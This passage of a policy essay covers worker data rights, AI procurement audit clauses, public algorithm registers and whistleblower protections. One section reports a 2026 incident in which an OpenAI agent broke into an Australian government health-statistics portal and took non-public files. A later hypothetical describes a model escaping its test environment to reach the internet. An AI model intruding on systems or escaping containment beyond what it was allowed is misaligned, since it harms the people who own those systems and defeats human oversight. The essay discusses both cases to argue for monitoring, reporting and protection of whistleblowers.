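Few dismissed drivers could manage three years of litigation without a union. A regulator can act for many people at once, and the Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber several times. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million in a decision that dealt partly with the online form for requesting data, which drivers had trouble finding in the app (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023). According to *Automated decisions*, a notice from France's data protection authority (CNIL), the Dutch authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions,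 following a complaint that a French human rights group made in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. Fines on this scale may change Uber's behaviour, but the money goes to the state, while the court's penalties went to the drivers.

Workers could soon find this route harder to use. The digital omnibus, the package that postponed parts of the AI Act, also includes proposed changes to the GDPR that the European Parliament is still debating. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the changes to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that a company could refuse a request by arguing that the worker really wanted evidence for an employment dispute, and could more easily defend an automated decision as necessary even if a human could have made it.

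The European Commission estimates that the package will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Some requests are probably a nuisance, and we would expect a trade union institute to dislike the proposal. But a worker who asks why an app dismissed them nearly always has a dispute with the company, so this ground for refusal would apply to the people who most need the data.

### The AI Act's two additions

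Metikoš complained in 2023 that the Commission's draft of the AI Act gave people no right to an explanation. Lawmakers later added one, in Article 86. A person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

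Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a manager reads a program's recommendation and then dismisses the cashier, the cashier could demand an explanation even if the Amsterdam court's narrow reading of the GDPR holds.

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act gives workers only a right to be informed. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, but the article doesn't require the employer to consult them.

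The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor performance, or allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits. A program that assigned shifts purely by availability might not count as high-risk. Aloisi and De Stefano also point out that some management software is too simple to meet the Act's definition of AI. A formula that ranks cashiers by items scanned per hour could fall outside that definition even if an employer used it to decide whom to dismiss.

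Article 26(7) takes effect on 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. Article 86 relies on the same high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help anyone much before then.

### Works councils in Germany and Spain

German employees can elect a works council, which represents them in dealings with their employer. Under section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act, the council can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense if its work requires one. Since June 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so employers can no longer dispute the need in those cases. The two sides must still agree on the expert, the fee and the questions the expert will address.

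Under Section 87, German employers also need the works council's agreement before introducing technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. A council could therefore delay the supermarket's scheduling program and bargain over how it treats people who can't work on Sundays, but it can't be sure of stopping the program, because the chair might side with the employer.

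These powers have limits. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed, and the council's say over monitoring therefore didn't apply. Fewer than half of German employees work somewhere with a works council.

A 2021 Spanish law on delivery riders created a simpler rule that applies well beyond delivery apps. Companies must tell their works councils the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or job loss. The duty applies even when a human manager is involved. The rule entitles representatives to information but not to a paid expert or a veto, so what they achieve depends on their bargaining strength. At the delivery company Just Eat, two large unions were strong enough to win a joint committee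 on the algorithm in a 2021 agreement.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive combines individual and collective rights in more detail than any of these laws, but it covers only people who work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU do this work.

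A platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. It must list the types of decision, the data used, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Workers receive a short version by their first day, and their representatives receive a detailed one. The platform must update both before making a change that affects working conditions. Regulators can also ask for the information. The platform may not process some data at all, including private conversations, emotional states and anything it could use to predict whether someone will join a union.

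Suppose a food delivery platform suspends a courier's account. Under the directive, a human must make that decision. The platform must give the courier written reasons by the time the suspension begins, and the courier can discuss them with a contact person authorized to explain the decision. If the courier asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the suspension violated the courier's rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

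At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives. This evaluation is the part of the directive that would detect a pattern like the one among the 300 cashiers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps, which can include changing the system or switching it off. The staff who oversee the system need the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

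Representatives can choose an expert to help them. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country concerned must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Smaller platforms don't have to pay, even though their algorithms may be just as hard to understand.

The directive gives employees' representatives the right to be consulted, with the help of a paid expert, but no veto, while the self-employed have rights to information, human oversight and review. Many couriers and drivers are self-employed on paper, so the directive's central provision presumes that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls the work. The platform can try to prove otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, blog post, 2026).

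Governments had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries tagged in a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About half of the others were debating bills at the start of December. Greece's labour ministry had sent parliament a bill in November that also covers AI in the wider labour market, according to *Στη Βουλή το νομοσχέδιο για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* (Καμήλαλης, 2026).

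The delay matters to workers because a directive binds governments and doesn't normally let a worker sue a private company. A courier in Warsaw must wait for a Polish law or rely on the GDPR. The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice and ask for fines, but such cases usually take years.

### Proposals for other workplaces

In April 2024, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, published a bill drafted by employment lawyers that would have covered ordinary employers as well as platforms. It would have required employers to assess the risks of a high-risk system, consult workers before using it, and keep a register of such systems. Workers would have had the right to a personal explanation of an important decision and a review by a human. Unions would have been able to obtain the data that an employer's systems used about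 their members and search it for patterns themselves.

Parliament has not passed the TUC's bill. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead relaxed Britain's version of Article 22, so companies can make more decisions by computer alone as long as they provide safeguards.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have required employers to notify workers about a wide range of automated tools, and he objected to the burden of sending notices about harmless ones. On 30 September 2026, he signed a successor, SB 947. Its sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), called the bills he signed that day the first of their kind in the country.

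SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. The worker must receive written notice, a description of the data used and the name of someone who can explain further.

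The added requirement for other evidence is useful because it is harder to satisfy with a symbolic review like Uber's. But an employer could claim that a score played only a secondary part, much as employers in New York City can exempt themselves from Local Law 144. SB 947 also focuses on discipline and dismissal, so it would probably do nothing for the supermarket cashier, who kept her job but lost hours. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center welcomes the new laws but thinks much more remains to be done (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

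The European Commission is preparing a law for all workplaces, the Quality Jobs Act, and planned to present it on 15 December 2026. A leaked draft would ban dismissal by algorithm and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026). Other leaked drafts would forbid employers to use AI on workers' brain data to assess their mental abilities, though governments could allow exceptions for purposes such as detecting fatigue in dangerous jobs. The text could still change before the Commission adopts it, according to *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026). Parliament and national governments must then agree on it, so workers are unlikely to benefit for several years.

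A union's right to request a review would go beyond the AI Act, which only requires employers to inform workers. Aloisi and De Stefano go further, arguing that workers have no real influence when employers announce a system shortly before installing it, and that collective bargaining should cover a system's design as well as its introduction. They also want employers to suspend harmful systems and to remain responsible for software they buy from others.

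### Whether workers use these rights

Nobody has reliable figures on how many workers ask for their data or how many works councils hire AI experts. The best evidence comes from organised campaigns. In its 2021 report *Managed by Bots*, Worker Info Exchange, which brought the Amsterdam cases with ADCU, described more than 500 data requests it had made for gig workers and complained of late, incomplete and confusing replies. Its experience probably isn't typical of ordinary employers, because it dealt with companies already in conflict with their workers.

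Pooling workers' data can reveal much more than any single reply to a data request. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers who had requested their own records. After Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023, its typical share of a fare rose from 25% to 29%. No driver could have established this alone, and the researchers needed neither Uber's permission nor access to its algorithm. The drivers were volunteers, so they may not be typical of Uber drivers. Still, the study shows how individual data rights can partly make up for the lack of a collective right.

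Even managers can't always explain the systems they use. In the OECD's survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, 27% worried that they couldn't easily follow the logic of their company's tools. A right to an explanation is worth much less if the employer has to guess at the explanation, so employers should insist on usable explanations when they buy the software.

### Gaming the system

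Employers' most reasonable objection is that workers who know the rules will manipulate them. If Uber published exactly what triggers a fraud alert, a dishonest driver could stay just below the limit. Even honest workers may neglect parts of the job that a published target doesn't measure. A cashier who knows that the program counts items per minute may stop helping customers who have trouble packing.

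Keeping a system's rules secret doesn't prevent workers from gaming them. In 2019, a Washington television station reported that ride-hailing drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a few minutes to push up fares. They had worked out the pricing rule from experience, without any legal right to see it. Secrecy also favors workers with the time and contacts to discover the rules.

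The risk of helping fraudsters depends on what the employer discloses. The Amsterdam court required disclosure of factors and their approximate weights, and the Platform Work Directive requires disclosure of the main parameters and their relative importance. Neither requires a company to publish the precise threshold for a fraud alert. A driver accused of fraud still needs to know what Uber thinks happened. An explanation such as "Your phone's location did not match the route on these four trips" would let an innocent driver answer the accusation, and would tell a fraudster little that the suspension hadn't already revealed.

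If cashiers respond to a speed target by being less helpful, the employer has probably chosen a bad target. Hiding the target might reduce the damage, but the employer would still be rewarding speed over helpfulness.

### Suppliers' secrets

The supermarket chain may object that the scheduling program belongs to its supplier, and that the contract forbids the chain to reveal how the program works. This is often true, and the supplier may have good reason to keep its method secret.

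The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the conflict between access rights and trade secrets in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to understand how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to produce the score. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different might be. If Dun & Bradstreet thought a full answer would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

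This kind of explanation reveals too little about the program for a competitor to rebuild it. A chain could tell the rejected 56-year-old that her application would have scored 74 instead of 58 if she had graduated fifteen years later, which would be very useful to a lawyer arguing age discrimination.

Representatives and experts need more detail than one worker does, so disclosure to them is riskier for suppliers. German works councils and their experts must already by law keep business secrets, and Spanish representatives have a similar duty. An employer can let them inspect sensitive documents on its premises, as AI developers do with outside evaluators.

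Consulting workers may also reduce productivity less than employers expect. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of jobs. Three firms are too few to establish this generally, and companies that agree to such an experiment may have unusually good relations with their staff.

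## Audit rights in public services

A benefits office that buys a program to flag suspicious claims may know as little about it as the supermarket chain knows about its supplier's scheduling software. Claimants usually can't turn to another benefits office the way a cashier can look for another employer, and a mistake can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

Public bodies need to audit what they buy from suppliers, and their rights to do so come mostly from contracts. Because public bodies also have power over people, others need to audit them, and those rights come mostly from legislation.

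### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district judged its teachers partly by a statistical program called EVAAS, which it bought from the software company SAS. The program estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results compared with the rest of the state. In 2012, the district set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers EVAAS rated ineffective. SAS treated its formula and code as trade secrets and did not show them to the teachers or the district.

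The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation of their EVAAS scores". The district did not check the scores either, so a mistyped test result or a bug in the code could have ended a teacher's career. The district told teachers that it could not promptly correct an error, because a new calculation would cost money and could change everyone else's score.

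Smith let the union's claim about unfair procedure go to trial but rejected its other constitutional claims. The two sides settled that October, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. Other courts don't have to follow Smith's ruling.

Smith did not think that SAS had to reveal its formula. He reasoned that if a public body can't treat people fairly while using a secret formula, it should stop using the formula for those decisions, and the company can keep its secret. The buyer therefore has to solve the problem, which is easiest before signing a contract. Houston could have insisted on a clause letting an independent expert recalculate a sample of scores in confidence. The clause would also have had to let a dismissed teacher's expert do the same, because an audit for the district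 alone would not have shown that teacher whether their own score was right.

### What to put in the contract

The EU has model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. A group of public buyers first published them in September 2023. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for all other systems, and a commentary. The clauses are non-binding templates, as Inside Privacy explains in *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. A buyer attaches them to an ordinary purchase contract.

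If the benefits office uses the full version, the supplier must document the risks it has identified, the measures it has taken and the tests it has run (European Commission, 2025). The office also needs logs that record the information used for each claim, the program version and the resulting score. The contract should specify how long the supplier keeps these logs, because if it deletes them after 30 days and a claimant appeals after 60, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

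The supplier must test the system before delivery and, if the office asks, in the office's own environment. A program that worked well on another city's records may fail on this city's if staff there fill in the forms differently. The clauses also require the two sides to choose the measures and thresholds in advance. For example, they could agree that the program may wrongly flag at most 2% of honest claims, and that the rate for claimants born abroad may be at most half a percentage point higher than for others. Without such an agreement, the supplier could run ten tests and report only the best result. A program that passes can still do a lot of harm, since an error rate of 2% on 20,000 honest claims a year would send investigators after 400 people who had done nothing wrong.

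AI systems need testing in use even if they were tested before delivery. Amsterdam's engineers corrected a welfare-fraud model that had wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality. When the city tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and more women instead, and the city abandoned the model. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, reported this with two other outlets in 2025.

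A supplier can also make an old test worthless by replacing the model. The office therefore needs notice of important changes, time to repeat its tests, and a right to keep the old version if the new one fails. Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, tells US federal agencies to seek contract terms that require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features. According to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*, agencies must also include terms on testing before they award a contract, monitoring afterwards, and ownership of data. Teams that include lawyers, privacy staff and IT specialists must look for gaps in auditability before the award.

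Those teams also look for signs that the agency would struggle to change supplier, because an agency that can't leave has little power to insist on its audit rights. For example, if a supplier holds ten years of case records in a format that only its own software can read, the agency may accept the supplier's refusal to be inspected.

OMB memorandum M-25-22 replaced a Biden-era one, according to the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that it applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a school district like Houston's could still sign a contract with no audit rights.

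Subcontractors are the easiest part to miss. The benefits program may run on a language model from a second company and store its logs with a third, neither of which has a contract with the office. The office can require its supplier to put the same audit duties into every contract further down the chain. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its provider the necessary information and technical access, according to myctrl.tools' copy of *Article 25.4*. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. But this agreement is between the two companies, so the office still needs its own clause.

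The light version of the EU clauses is much weaker. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law, pointed out that most public purchases of AI would probably fall under the light version of the 2023 text, which has no default clause on compliance and audit. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the March 2025 update "really minor". The commentary on the clauses suggests audit mechanisms even for systems that pose no clear risk, according to Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, but the buyer has to know enough to add them. A chatbot that tells people which benefits to apply for might not count as high-risk, though its bad advice could cost a family months of income. Audit should be the default in both versions, and a buyer who doesn't need it could delete the clause.

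Suppliers can reasonably object if 300 towns buy the same program and each sends its own auditor. The towns could share one audit of the program, as small employers could, and each check only its own settings and data.

### Assessments and inspections under the AI Act

A public body with excellent contracts may still use a system unfairly, and it has little reason to disclose this. Article 27 of the AI Act therefore requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The same duty applies to private companies that provide public services and, for some uses, to banks and insurers.

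The benefits office would have to describe:

- how it will use the program, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the program is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people face
- how staff will oversee the program
- what the office will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

Writing this down forces the office to consider how the program might affect single parents or people with poor Dutch before it scores them. But the office does its own assessment, and may reuse an earlier one from a similar case or one by the supplier. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The public sees only a summary in an EU database, and entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public.

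Article 77 gives a stronger right to bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and data protection authorities. They can obtain any documentation the Act requires for a high-risk system if they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether someone has broken the law, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests, and the authority must involve it closely in them. An equality commission could read the benefits office's assessment, notice that nobody had compared error rates by sex, and ask for that comparison. Article 77 also covers private employers, so the commission could do the same with the supermarket's hiring program.

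This power lets a commission find patterns that no single claimant could see. But it depends on documents, most of which developers and deployers won't have to produce until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. It also depends on cooperation between regulators. In its digital omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission wanted rights bodies to get documents through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from companies. That would spare a small equality commission some arguments with company lawyers but also let a slow regulator hold up its investigation.

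### Nine Dutch algorithms

National audit offices could examine government algorithms long before the AI Act, because most have the legal power to inspect government records. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit used this power to examine nine algorithms, whose uses ranged from predicting crime to checking passport photographs. It assessed each against its 2021 framework, which covered governance, data and models, privacy, and computer security.

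Three of the nine audited algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs, but had not agreed with the supplier on how to divide responsibilities. The audit found that the office couldn't independently establish whether the algorithm worked properly, which is the situation the contract clauses are meant to prevent.

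The examination was an audit in the strict sense, but it sacrificed some depth for breadth. It focused on whether the organisations had proper controls and did not try to measure how each algorithm had treated thousands of people. An agency with good paperwork could therefore pass even if its algorithm was mediocre. The nine cases also can't show how common failures are across government, because the Court chose them rather than sampling at random.

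### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists examined one system in more depth, a machine-learning model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on benefits by their supposed risk of fraud. City investigators called in people with high scores. The consultancy Accenture built the first version. Rotterdam stopped using the model after several critics, including the city's own court of audit, warned that it could be biased.

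Lighthouse Reports asked for the details under freedom-of-information law. After a long exchange, Rotterdam released the model, its code and, apparently by mistake, its training data on 12,707 past investigations. The journalists could therefore run the model themselves, which outside testers of a deployed government system can almost never do. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which Lighthouse Reports published with WIRED, describes how they varied one characteristic of an invented person at a time to see how the score changed.

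The model used 315 pieces of information. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's score. Some inputs were caseworkers' impressions, and converting written comments into numbers meant that a favourable remark could count the same as an unfavourable one. The model was not much better than chance at identifying people who had broken the rules.

These findings don't show how much fraud each group commits, and no one could determine that from the same data. The city had not chosen all its past investigations at random, so if staff had looked harder at single mothers, they would have found more of those mothers' mistakes, and the model would have learned to score them as higher risk. A city that can't tell whether the scores reflect real risk or its own past habits shouldn't use them to decide whose home life to investigate.

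Rotterdam deserves credit for releasing the model, as other authorities refused similar requests. Releasing a model in use could help fraudsters avoid detection, but Rotterdam had already retired this one. That also meant the investigation came too late for everyone the model had scored. Freedom-of-information law is also a poor way to get data this personal. An audit office or rights body could run the same tests in a secure setting while the system is still in use, and publish only the results.

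### Public registers

Nobody can ask for a model they don't know exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki began publishing registers of their algorithms in 2020, and some national governments have followed. A useful entry covers what a system does, who supplied it, what data it uses, how people oversee it and where to complain.

Britain has a detailed template for recording the algorithmic tools that public bodies use, called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In February 2024, the government said it would make these records compulsory for central departments. In late November, the *Guardian* found only nine records on the official site, and no Whitehall department had added one since the announcement. By then the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had identified at least 55 automated tools used by public bodies, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the charity included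 police forces and other bodies that the rule doesn't cover. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 official records in January 2025, and the register has grown since.

One missing record was for a model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in claims for advance payments. The department's own analysis had found that the model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned this in December 2024 through a freedom-of-information request by the Public Law Project.

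It is hard to judge how complete a register is without a separate count of the systems in use. The Netherlands Court of Audit made such a count in 2024 by surveying 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only about 5% were in the Dutch public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Registration was voluntary for most of these systems, but New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that someone has to look for omissions even when registration is compulsory. The AI Act goes further than Britain's rules by forbidding public bodies to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. An audit office could enforce such a rule by comparing the database with records of what each department has bought.

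### The Medicare breach

A contract can't help a public body that is harmed by an AI system it never bought. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models the task of researching medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal run by the government agency Services Australia. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

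| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
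| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had obtained no personal details, and that the non-public data were aggregated figures the government has since published, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). But Services Australia needed to know how the agent got in, what it had copied and whether it might return, and OpenAI held much of the evidence. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting material, but the agency had no contract under which it could have demanded them.

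An agency in this position needs three powers, or a regulator that can use them on its behalf. The first is a right to prompt notice, sent to a contact point staffed day and night. The second is a right to the evidence, including the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and copies of any files it took. The developer would also have to preserve this material while the agency investigates. The third is the power to have independent experts test whether the same model, or its successor, would do it again. A regulator is better placed to hold the last two powers, because few agencies have staff who can interpret an agent's transcripts, and a company shouldn't have to negotiate separately with every hospital and tax office its agents reach.

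Australia has proposed parts of this. A government review of the case, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider compulsory safety reports with deadlines. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place during both development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. EconoTimes adds that they would have to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and keep up with revised standards.

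*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks or report too slowly, and that the government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

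A reporting deadline that ran from the day OpenAI recorded the incident could have removed most of the 29 days before the email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through billions of old runs. A reporting duty therefore has to come with a duty to monitor agents while they work. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, and that it would support compulsory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

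The right to evaluate also has to cover models that a company runs only internally. If the Institute had tested only the models on sale, it would have examined versions with the usual safeguards and might never have seen the one that broke into the portal. The inquiry proposed placing independent experts inside the leading companies to report findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia, but that condition wouldn't apply to a company that trains its models elsewhere. Binding a foreign developer probably requires conditions on selling to Australian customers, which would put more pressure on OpenAI than on a laboratory with no customers there.

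Close ties with AI companies could also make government oversight less independent. The rapid review suggests secondments and staff exchanges between the government and frontier AI companies, and getting the companies to set up more research in Australia so that the government has more influence over them. Exchanges would help with the skills shortage that worries the Australian Computer Society, which asked where the people to do the testing would come from. But an official who hopes for a job at OpenAI, or has just returned from one, shouldn't lead an investigation of the company. A government that is seeking a company's investment may also hesitate to fine it.

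None of this is law yet, and Information Age expects legislation in 2027. The government has not specified penalty amounts or the number of hours allowed for reporting. The inquiry's final report made more than 40 recommendations, which Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* says the government must now consider.

Services Australia lost time as well. Its staff took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. PM&C found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. The Australian National Audit Office had already judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" in 2024, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*, and the agency agreed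 to ten recommendations. That audit did not concern AI agents, and better preparation might not have prevented this incident. If Australia gives its agencies a right to rapid warnings, the audit office should also check that staff read them.

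## Which warnings from AI company staff the law protects

OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach weeks before it told Services Australia. During that time, anyone on its security team could have emailed the agency. Whether OpenAI could legally have fired them for it depends on where they worked, what kind of contract they had and whether the breach was illegal.

A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids punishing someone for making it. Every whistleblower law covers only some reports, and a worker who misjudges the limits can lose their job with no legal remedy.

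### Four tests

To count as a protected disclosure, a report has to pass four tests:

1. Speaker: does the law cover this person, who may be an employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator?
2. Subject: does it cover this kind of problem, such as a broken law or a danger to the public?
3. Recipient: does it cover reports to this regulator, manager or journalist?
4. Belief: how sure does the person have to be?

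A good-faith standard requires only that the worker be honest. A standard of "reasonable belief" or "reasonable cause" also requires that someone with the same facts and training could reach the same conclusion, though the worker can still be wrong under either standard.

Suppose a contractor tests models at an AI laboratory in San Francisco. In 6 of 200 test runs, a new model breaks out of its test environment and reaches the open internet. The laboratory plans to keep using the model in-house without fixing the problem. The contractor reasonably believes that the model could get into a hospital's computers and that ten or twenty patients might die. She tells a federal regulator, although as far as she knows the laboratory has broken no law.

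The table shows whether each law would protect her, and how the answer changes if she is an employee, tells only her manager or goes to a newspaper. For New York, the EU and Britain, it assumes she works there.

| Law | Contractor tells a regulator | Employee tells a regulator | Employee tells only a manager | Employee tells the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts (US financial law) | No | No | No | No |
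| California's general whistleblower law | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 (California's frontier AI law) | No | No, unless she does safety work and fears a larger disaster | No, with the same exception | No |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes, usually after telling the company | Yes, usually after telling the company | Yes | No |
| US laws on government contractors | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
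| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Probably | Probably | Unclear | No |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | If the danger involves a breach of the Act | If the danger involves a breach of the Act | If the danger involves a breach of the Act | If there is a breach and she meets further conditions |
| Britain's public-interest disclosure law | If a listed regulator covers the danger | If a listed regulator covers the danger | Yes | Sometimes |

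### Fraud and broken laws

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has usually passed whistleblower laws after scandals, so each law covers the kind of wrongdoing that led to it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds, or a violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It covers reports to a federal agency, Congress, or a manager. The act mainly concerns companies with publicly traded securities, such as Alphabet and Meta.

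Courts and officials have disagreed about whom Sarbanes-Oxley covers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recount a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors.

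Sarbanes-Oxley might cover the tester if she worked at a listed company, but it wouldn't cover her warning. She would have a better case if she knew that the laboratory had told investors its models had never escaped. A worker worried about hospital patients may therefore have to base her report to the authorities on what the company told its shareholders.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects reports about violations of securities law, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC. Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. Sarbanes-Oxley does cover reports to managers, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for complaints. An employee who takes a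 financial concern to a manager first, as most companies prefer, can therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, is much broader. It protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about something they have reasonable cause to believe violates a federal, state or local law or regulation. If the engineer who saw the résumé program mark down people with old degrees worked in California, the statute would probably protect them for reporting it, because age discrimination in hiring is illegal.

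Section 1102.5 would not help the tester, because she has no violation to report. Being a contractor would not necessarily exclude her, because California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that she is independent of its control, does work outside its usual business, and has a trade of her own. A person who tests models for a company that makes them might well be an employee, even if her contract says otherwise.

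### New York and government contractors

New York's general statute would protect the tester if she worked there. Since 2022, it has covered individual contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Before going to a public body, she must normally try to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the company would destroy evidence.

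According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York the exception. Illinois has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025, but neither state's law protects a tester in San Francisco.

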